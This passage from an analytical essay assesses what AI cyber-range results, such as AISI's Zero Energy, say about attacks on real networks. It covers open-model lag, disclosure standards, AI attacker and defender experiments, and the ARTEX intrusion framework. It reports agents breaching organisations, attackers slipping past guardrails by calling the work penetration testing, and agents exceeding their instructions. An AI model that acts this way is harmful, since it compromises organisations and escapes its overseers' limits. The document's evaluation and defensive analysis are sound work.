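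Ranges as long as The Last Ones could in principle extend the scale. A model with an 80% time horizon of 14 hours should complete a 20-hour task in roughly 59% of runs if the slope is 2, and 76% if it is 0.5. The later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 runs, which fits this prediction. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, which would fit less well if its time horizon were also 14 hours, though a horizon that long is hard to rule out with ten runs. One range with an estimated human time is not enough to test whether the scale works for ranges, and the 14-hour estimate comes from a smaller token budget than the range runs used.

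### How many months open models are behind

The lag between closed and open-weight models shows how long defenders may have before a capability becomes available without safeguards. To estimate it, AISI finds a closed model with similar results and takes the difference between the release dates:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the matching closed model

AISI found that on narrow tasks GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which gives a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which gives a lag of just under seven months. The lag therefore differs between narrow tasks and ranges, but closed models are released at intervals, so a slightly different result can change which model is the closest match. Here, matching Opus 4.5 instead of Opus 4.6 adds about three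 months to the lag.

DeepSeek V4-Pro shows a wider gap. On narrow tasks it matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then. Its lag on the range is therefore more than seven months, but AISI found no model that matched its performance, so the exact lag is unknown. AISI's headline estimate of 4 to 7 months excludes this result. The estimate is fair for GLM-5.2, the strongest open model AISI had tested, but it understates how far DeepSeek V4-Pro lags as an autonomous attacker.

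In both cases the open model looks weaker on the range than on the narrow tasks. The record of steps cannot show whether the cause is weak planning or a single hard step. The set-up may also contribute, because AISI did not adapt it to the open models and thinks the results slightly underestimate them. A poorly suited scaffold could reduce performance more over a 100-million-token run than on a short task.

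AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. This is right for estimating general cyber skill. But ranges are the more relevant test of when criminals could run a whole attack without supervision, so the longer lag on ranges deserves more weight than it gets in the headline.

The narrow comparison used only 70 of the 96 tasks in AISI's suite, to allow comparison with older results. AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, but only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level. With five attempts per task, a difference of 15 percentage points at that level could easily go undetected in the 40 attempts. AISI also repeated the comparison on all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per attempt instead of 2.5 million, and the matching closed models stayed the same. This is a good check because the smaller budget might have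 hidden an advantage for the closed models.

At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, a closed model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open one. A comparison at equal cost would therefore allow about 71 DeepSeek V4-Pro runs for each Opus 4.5 run. If DeepSeek V4-Pro had even a 1% chance of completing the range in a run, 71 independent runs would give about a 51% chance of at least one completion, but the extra runs would not help if its chance were effectively zero.

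### Kimi K3 and a shrinking lag

In a preliminary assessment published in July 2026, AISI and CAISI found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

AISI's method can turn this into a rough estimate of how many months Kimi K3 lags behind closed models. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, and the closed model with the closest published average is Opus 4.6, with 16. Kimi K3's developer had announced that it would release the weights at the end of July, nearly six months after Opus 4.6's release. This estimate assumes that both models were tested under the same conditions. It also depends on which date counts as Kimi K3's release, because AISI and CAISI tested the model before the weights were due. For misuse, the right date is when the weights are released, because only then can people run the model outside its developer's control.

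AISI concluded that the gap had narrowed, from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 to 4 to 7 months. The time available to defenders did shrink on these estimates. But the frontier was also moving faster, so each month of lag represented a larger difference in capability. Dividing the lag by the doubling time of the frontier gives the gap in doublings of the time horizon:

| Period | Lag | Doubling time | Gap in doublings |
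|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | 8 months | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | 4.7 months | 0.85 to 1.5 |

By this calculation, the open models had not moved closer to the frontier in capability. The small increase in the last column means little, because the periods used for the two doubling times don't exactly match those used for the lags. A faster doubling time for 2026, which the results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 suggest, would make the gap even larger. The lag can therefore shorten even if open models only keep pace with the frontier.

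Forecasts based on the lag need care for the same reason. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC, citing AISI, gave a lag of 4 to 6 months and expected open models comparable to GPT-6 Astra during 2027. Adding that lag to Astra's release in September 2026 gives January to March 2027. But AISI's estimate measured how long open models took to match closed models from before the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI had warned in July that it did not predict whether open models would reproduce those jumps. Haigh's window of a whole year therefore seems more defensible than the three-month window from adding the lag to the release date.

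### What a report must disclose

Before anyone can set a score beside one from another report, both reports need to give the following information:

| What to disclose | Why a comparison needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, test dates and whether safeguards were on | Two versions of Mythos Preview had 3 and 6 completions on one range |
| Version of the environment, number of tasks and any known faults | AISI has used both 70 tasks and its full narrow suite |
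| Starting position, instructions, objective and active defences | "Hardened" can describe a product or a network, with or without a security team |
| Token, time and cost limits, and how runs that reached them were counted | A low score may only mean that the run ended too early |
| Scaffold, tools and internet access | Two models can differ because one had better software around it |
| Success rule, with the number of runs started, excluded and successful | GPT-6 Astra scored 59% or 90% on the same scenarios |

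Derived figures need some additional details. A time horizon should come with its success level, its slope and the length of the longest task. A lag should come with the name of the matching closed model, both release dates and the rule for deciding that two models match.

Publishing raw counts for each task or range would do the most good for the least effort. Readers have to work backwards from AISI's percentages on expert tasks to find that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview probably differed by three runs. Counts for each task would also let readers check whether the two models failed on the same tasks.

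Evaluators have good reasons to keep some details private. Irregular withheld technical details of the flaws that GPT-6 Astra found because those flaws may still exist in deployed systems, and AISI would spoil its tasks by publishing them. But disclosing a token limit, a run count or a list of active protections would help an attacker very little. If a report omits one of these conditions, readers can still compare the models within it, provided the condition was the same for all of them, but its scores should not be ranked against those in another report.

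## What range results show about attacks on real networks

Most people who read about Zero Energy want to know whether the same agents could break into a real company. The answer depends on the result's external validity, which is the degree to which it holds outside the test. To get from "this agent completed this range" to "this agent could compromise organisations of this kind", one has to accept five premises:

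- The organisations' networks resemble the range in the ways that matter to the attack.
- A real attacker can reach the starting position that the evaluators gave the agent.
- Defenders would not stop the attack.
- The attacker can use the model without its safeguards.
- The attacker's aim is no harder to achieve than the range's objective.

AISI accepts that several of these can fail. According to Mathur, it said that a real attacker would face the developer's safeguards and monitoring, need initial access, and have to avoid or outpace any security team.

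An invented example shows how much each premise can matter. An attacker gets inside 30% of the organisations it tries. Half of those have a route that an agent could use, and where there is one, the agent completes it 95% of the time unless someone intervenes. Defenders fail to intervene in time in 60% of cases. The chance of compromising an organisation picked at random is

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.6 ≈ 0.086

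or about 9%. Runs on a range estimate only the 95%. Raising that figure to 100% would add less than half a percentage point to the result, while doubling the share of organisations that the attacker can enter would double it. Once a model completes nearly every run, most of the uncertainty about real attacks lies in factors that the range does not test.

The NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with one of four things: an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote service, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. The agents on Zero Energy could reach internal systems but had no passwords, whereas an intruder who starts with a valid account already has one. The range's starting position was therefore better than some real ones and worse than others.

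Whether the premise about safeguards holds depends on the model. Since August 2026, attackers have used ARTEX, an open-source program that directs AI agents through an intrusion and can be connected to many models. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the FBI found attackers mostly choose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. One reason was that these models had no observable guardrails when users presented the work as penetration testing (authorised attacks to find weaknesses). Safeguards are hardly a barrier with models like these, but they matter more for Astra, whose weights OpenAI has not released. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon has observed criminals stealing the keys that give paying customers access to AI models. However, a stolen key normally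 leaves the developer's filters in place.

The objective, the password hash on Zero Energy, gives control of the Windows systems in the research domain. A thief seeking research files could probably open them with that control but would still have to copy them out of the network. A ransomware gang might need control of all three parts of the network, and a fraudster might need only one mailbox.

### What Zero Energy left out

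AISI's own list of caveats, as relayed by Help Net Security, includes six omissions that bear on how closely Zero Energy resembles a real network. Some made the range easier than a network that has the missing item, and others made it harder:

| Missing from Zero Energy | Effect on the range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security team | Easier | Nobody investigated alerts or disconnected machines |
| Cloud identity services | Unknown | They remove some weaknesses and add others |
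| Real users | Probably harder | There was nobody to deceive and no careless behaviour to exploit |
| Legacy systems | Harder | Old, neglected machines are often the easiest to attack |
| Credential Guard | Easier, or no difference | It protects stored credentials, but perhaps not on the agents' route |
| Patches from September 2026 onwards | Easier, or no difference | They matter only if an agent used a flaw that they fix |

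The most important omission is probably the security team. How much a team would help depends on how quickly it reacts. If an attack started at 6 p.m. and took 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, it would finish at about 9:24 the next morning. A company that checks alerts only during office hours would often be too late, while a team on duty all night would have many hours to notice the attack.

Zero Energy had no cloud identity services, which check logins for a company's applications from outside its own network. AISI noted that most organisations rely on them. An agent attacking a typical company would therefore encounter these services, and perhaps fewer Active Directory servers than in the range. Results from the range alone don't show whether that would help or hinder the agent. The effect of the network's small size is also uncertain, because a larger network takes longer to search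 but gives administrators more opportunities to make mistakes.

Users can also hinder an attacker, for instance by reporting a strange login. The table entry is "probably harder" because phishing and valid accounts are among the most common ways into large organisations, which suggests that users help attackers more often than they catch them.

The evidence on legacy systems is better. The FBI considers ARTEX particularly effective against overlooked systems, such as supplier portals and legacy services. Zero Energy had no such systems, so agents had to attack services its designers had deliberately secured.

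AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, by which time the range was more than two months behind on patches. Many real networks are also behind. According to the NCSC's annual review, as summarised in techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, even state-linked intruders often exploited flaws for which a patch was available but had not been applied in time.

Whether the omissions made Zero Energy too easy therefore depends on which real network it is compared with. A bank with a round-the-clock security team, Credential Guard and quick patching has most of the protections that the range lacked. A manufacturer with neglected servers and no security team lacks those protections too, and has the weak points that AISI left out. Twelve successes in 12 runs are much stronger evidence about the manufacturer than about the bank, if an attacker can get inside.

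### AISI's floor and the NCSC's warning

AISI described its findings as a conservative estimate of the two Astra models' capabilities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. It said that better scaffolding, bigger budgets or a human steering the agent could improve the results, and that the models' original research led it to believe they could do more than it had observed.

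Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, sounded more cautious. He told Infosecurity Magazine that the results were not proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, nor evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK enterprise networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters.

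These statements are consistent because they are about different things. AISI's floor applies to what the models can do under test conditions, not to their success against real companies, which a security team could push below anything AISI measured. The floor also means little for completion rates on Zero Energy. The models completed every run there that wasn't cut short, so a better scaffold could make them faster or cheaper but not more successful. AISI's claim that the models' capabilities exceed what it has shown is a prediction about harder targets. The models' behaviour makes it plausible, but AISI has yet to test it.

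Haigh's two negative statements and his positive one are also compatible. He denies that the models can reliably defeat *any* hardened organisation and thinks they can probably defeat *some* ordinary ones. The second claim needs far less evidence. Suppose that there were 5,000 enterprise networks and that a model had only a 1 in 1,000 chance against each, independently of the others. The chance that it could compromise at least one is

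1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

The weakness of Haigh's claim is that it would be true whether 0.1% or 40% of companies were less secure than the range, and the right response for a company or a government depends heavily on that share. The claim also rests at least as much on the NCSC's knowledge of British networks as on Zero Energy. The range result alone gives no grounds for estimating that share.

Haigh said that such attacks would be detectable but that detection helps only if defenders react in time, according to Diario TI. This fits his statement about capable security teams, but it is an expert judgement. Zero Energy did not test it, because nobody was there to react.

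### Experiments with AI defenders

A few experiments have put a defender on the network. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack and defend the same range at the same time. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, told to imitate one of five well-known hacking groups linked to governments. The defender was either the same model or a specialised one from Alias Robotics, the security company where many of the researchers work. Running each pairing on two ranges, an enterprise network and a military one, gave 20 experiments.

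The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and used that time to change credentials and tighten firewall rules. It then watched logs and alerts, and could block addresses, lock accounts or isolate services. Each experiment lasted about six hours. The researchers counted the network as compromised if the attacker gained domain-level control or took over at least three machines by moving through the network.

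All ten experiments on the enterprise range ended in compromise, with 2 to 12 machines taken over. All ten on the military range ended with the attack defeated or in a stalemate. This pattern held regardless of which hacking group or defender was used. The 20 experiments are therefore closer to two independent observations, one per network, than to 20, and they cannot show how often an AI defender would protect a real company.

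These results don't even show that the defender protected the military range. In earlier work, an unopposed AI attacker needed about 48 hours in total to take over a military-grade range completely, compared with 4 hours for an enterprise one. If those ranges were similar to the new ones, five and a half hours was enough time to take over the enterprise network and far too little for the military network, with or without a defender. Balassone and colleagues argue that longer sessions would not have changed the result, because the attackers on the military range had run out of promising routes and were repeating the same scans. They may be right, but the attackers could have run out of routes because of the network itself as easily as because of the defender. Separating the two would require running the same attacker on the same range for the same time without a defender. Their earlier work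 included undefended runs, and found that AI defenders reduced attackers' success by between 0 and 55%.

The enterprise result is more informative because it shows that an active defender with a head start can fail repeatedly, at least when the defender is an AI agent. In eight of the ten experiments, the attacker took over the defender's software for managing machines and used it to control those machines. Defensive tools may therefore give an attacker a new route as well as new obstacles, so a defended range isn't necessarily harder. The experiments don't contradict Haigh, though, because he had in mind a capable security team rather than an AI agent that reads logs.

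The consulting firm Booz Allen tested models against a defended Active Directory network, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. It used traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors to score how far each model got, instead of relying on the model's own claims. Only Claude Mythos reached full control of the domain. The models worked without supporting software, so the others might have got further with good software around them. Scoring from logs would be useful in any range because the same records show when a security team could first have noticed the attack, though not whether the team would have acted.

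### Searches for faults in real systems

A system that AISI runs itself has some of what Zero Energy lacked. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, describes a two-week search for faults in a staging copy of the institute's research platform, which is a separate version for trying out changes. The copy had no planted attack path and ran on Amazon's cloud with the same defences and detection systems as the live platform, but it contained no real data.

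AISI assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access. It tried three methods: a coding agent that reviewed the source code, an autonomous agent that probed the running system, and a security researcher who directed a model and approved each action. The code review produced the most reports of serious faults, but many were minor or impossible to exploit, and AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort them. The other two methods both found a previously unknown fault. An ordinary user could chain five independent steps to reach other users' work and data without those users doing anything. One model found this attack for less than £150 in tokens.

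This is good evidence that an agent can find a multi-step route through a real cloud system, which Zero Energy could not show. It does not show how common such routes are, because the exercise covered a single organisation, the agents started as insiders, and AISI reports no success rate. In the same exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials.

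The UK government's search covered more organisations but tested a smaller part of an attack. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the government's technology department, describes how the centre used frontier models for defence. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reports that teams met each week, built their own tools and scanned public code repositories from nine departments. They found 407 vulnerabilities for about £13,000 in tokens, according to Leodex's *UK Government AI Hackathons Uncover 407 Vulnerabilities for $16K*. That is about £32 each, excluding staff time. Some could have let an attacker get past a login or run code on a government system. The departments fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited them. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises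 greater safeguards* reports that by October, two government pilot schemes had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities.

The count of 407 can't be turned into a success rate without the number of faults the models missed or the amount of code they searched, and neither is given. Finding faults for a system's owner also differs from a covert attack. The owner can give the model source code, documentation and an account, and it doesn't matter if the model sets off alarms. A false report wastes an engineer's time, but a failed attempt in a real attack may warn the defenders. The owner can also stop once the fault is proven, while an attacker has to reach the vulnerable system, exploit the fault where other protections may block it, move on from there and take something of value, preferably before anyone notices.

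The owner's task is harder in one respect, because the owner wants to find every serious flaw, while an attacker may need only one. The government's code was also public, so an attacker with the same models could have searched it too. The hackathons are therefore fairly strong evidence that models help people find flaws in real software, but weak evidence that an agent could carry out an intrusion alone. AISI's exercise comes closer to an intrusion because its agent had to exploit the flaws it found in a running system.

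### A real intrusion and the attempts nobody sees

In October 2026, attackers used ARTEX in a supply-chain attack, going through ConnectWise, whose products include cloud backup, to reach its customers. Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. The attackers tried to get into more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 environments, and the security company Huntress identified at least 162 that were compromised.

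One such case is enough to show that attackers using AI agents can compromise real organisations, including through the cloud services that Zero Energy left out. It doesn't show that the agents could have done it without people to choose the supplier and plan the campaign.

Dividing 162 by 2,250 gives about 7%, but this isn't a reliable success rate. Huntress's figure of 162 is a minimum, so the true share may be higher. All the attempts also came from one campaign that exploited a single supplier, and a group without that advantage might have failed almost everywhere. The meaning of the 2,250 figure also changed as the story spread. Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) quotes the FBI as describing "attempted authentication" against those customers, while Infosecurity Magazine reported that the attack had "enabled access" to them.

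Most incidents are reported without a count of attempts. In November 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents involving tools like ARTEX, but it gave no number, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Even a count of incidents would not have shown the success rate, because organisations call for help when an attack succeeds or comes close, and may never notice one that fails at the first password. Suppose agents attack 10,000 networks and compromise 100. If investigators learn of 80 successes and 20 failures, the success rate in their files is 80%, although the true rate is 1%. The recorded rate can also be too low if the most skilful intrusions remain undetected.

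Decoys can record some of the missing attempts. Amazon runs sensors that look like vulnerable systems, and they recorded activity by ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026. Such records show what agents try and how often, even when the same attempt would have failed elsewhere. But decoys don't have a real network's defenses behind them, so they improve the count of attempts without showing how many would succeed against a real network.

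The incidents do provide evidence about speed and detection. The FBI reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, though these may be only the fastest. The tool's noisy traffic may trigger alerts, but defenders have little time to respond. This agrees with Haigh's view that detection is useful only if someone acts on it quickly.

Real intrusions also seem to need less originality than Zero Energy did. CISA said that these tools mainly add speed and scale, and do not change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. The NCSC also saw no case in which AI had made a new class of attack possible, though its review covers the year to August 2026 and ends before Astra's release. An agent can do a lot of damage with familiar weaknesses, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is no evidence that it, or a weaker model, would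 fail against a neglected network. The cheap models that many ARTEX users prefer would probably fail on Zero Energy as well.

### Capability, help to attackers and likelihood of harm

A range measures an agent's capability, meaning what it can do alone under the test conditions. It does not measure how much more a human attacker can achieve with the agent than without it. AISI did not measure this for the Astra models. With the same agent, and therefore the same range score, an experienced team might go from succeeding in 60% of its attacks to 65%, while a beginner might go from 1% to 20%.

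An agent that cannot complete a range can still be very useful to someone who does the part it fails at. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which suspected Chinese state hackers used Claude Code, its coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations and breached several. Newsmax's *Foreign Spies Deploying AI in Cyberattacks* (2025) gives Anthropic's estimate that the AI system automated 80% to 90% of the operation. The system might have achieved much less than that alone, because the remaining work may have included decisions without which every attack would have failed. To measure how much an agent helps attackers, evaluators need to compare people who have the agent with people who don't.

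Agents have also breached real organisations without a criminal directing them. ITPro reports that OpenAI admitted a combination of its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face and reached its production database. This is more direct evidence of autonomous capability than the ConnectWise attack, but it is poor evidence about criminal use, because no outside attacker had to obtain the models or get past their safeguards.

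The likelihood of harm also depends on things that neither kind of test measures, such as how many people want to attack, whom they choose and how much damage a successful attack does. Automation can increase harm even if each attempt is less likely to work. A group that makes 100 careful attacks with a 20% success rate compromises 20 organisations on average. If agents let it make 5,000 attacks with a 2% success rate, it compromises 100. The NCSC's warning that British infrastructure will probably suffer repeated AI-powered attacks within two years is a judgement about the likelihood of harm. It depends on the intentions of hostile states and the condition of old equipment, so a range score could support only a small part of it.

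### A study that would test prediction

To find out how well range scores predict real attacks, evaluators could record their forecasts and then run authorised exercises on live networks. They would first define the organisations they want to draw conclusions about, such as British companies with more than 250 employees, and sample across sectors, sizes, cloud use and levels of security staffing. Companies that know their security is poor may refuse to take part, so evaluators should record who declined and compare them with those who took part.

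A single range score can predict which models will do better against real companies, but not which companies will be breached, because a model's score is the same for every company. A study to test this would therefore assign each company at random to one of two models with very different scores. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would be a natural pair because they had opposite results on Zero Energy. Using both models on the same company would be less reliable, because its security team would learn from the first attack. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, the study would need about 40 companies per model, by the calculation given earlier for comparing two rates.

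As in the planned redesign of Zero Energy, some runs would start outside the network and others inside it. Here, the inside runs would start with an ordinary employee's account. Only a few people at each company would know the dates, so that its security team would respond as it normally does. The objective would be harmless, such as reading a marked file that the evaluators placed where valuable data is kept. A further group of human testers would work with and without an agent, to measure how much the agent helps.

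Before each exercise, forecasters would write down the probability that the agent will succeed. One group would know the range scores and the other would know only the company's security controls. Evaluators can compare the two with the Brier score, which is the average of

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Someone who gives 80% for each of five companies, four of which then fall, scores 0.16. If forecasters with the range scores did no better than those without them, the ranges would be adding nothing to what a security questionnaire already shows.

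Researchers have to make forecasts before they see range results, because almost any outcome is easy to explain afterwards. Engadget reported AISI's prediction that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. The prediction was useful because it could turn out to be wrong. Its failure showed that experts had misjudged either the models or the range, whereas without a forecast the result might have seemed unsurprising.

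Live exercises are riskier than ranges. A company's consent does not cover its suppliers or cloud provider, and AISI's July incident showed that agents may go beyond their instructions. Supervisors would have to watch each run, keep the agent within agreed systems and be able to stop it at once. They should record every intervention, since stopping an agent that was about to succeed would otherwise look like a successful defence. This supervision would be most of the expense, since running an agent costs little.

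Britain may soon have part of the structure for a study of AI agents on real networks. The NCSC planned to launch a first version of a Cyber Adversary Simulation scheme in late 2026, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. The scheme will vet suppliers that carry out simulated attacks. It is not itself such a study, but those suppliers could run one if companies agreed to share their results, including the failed attacks that incident reports leave out.
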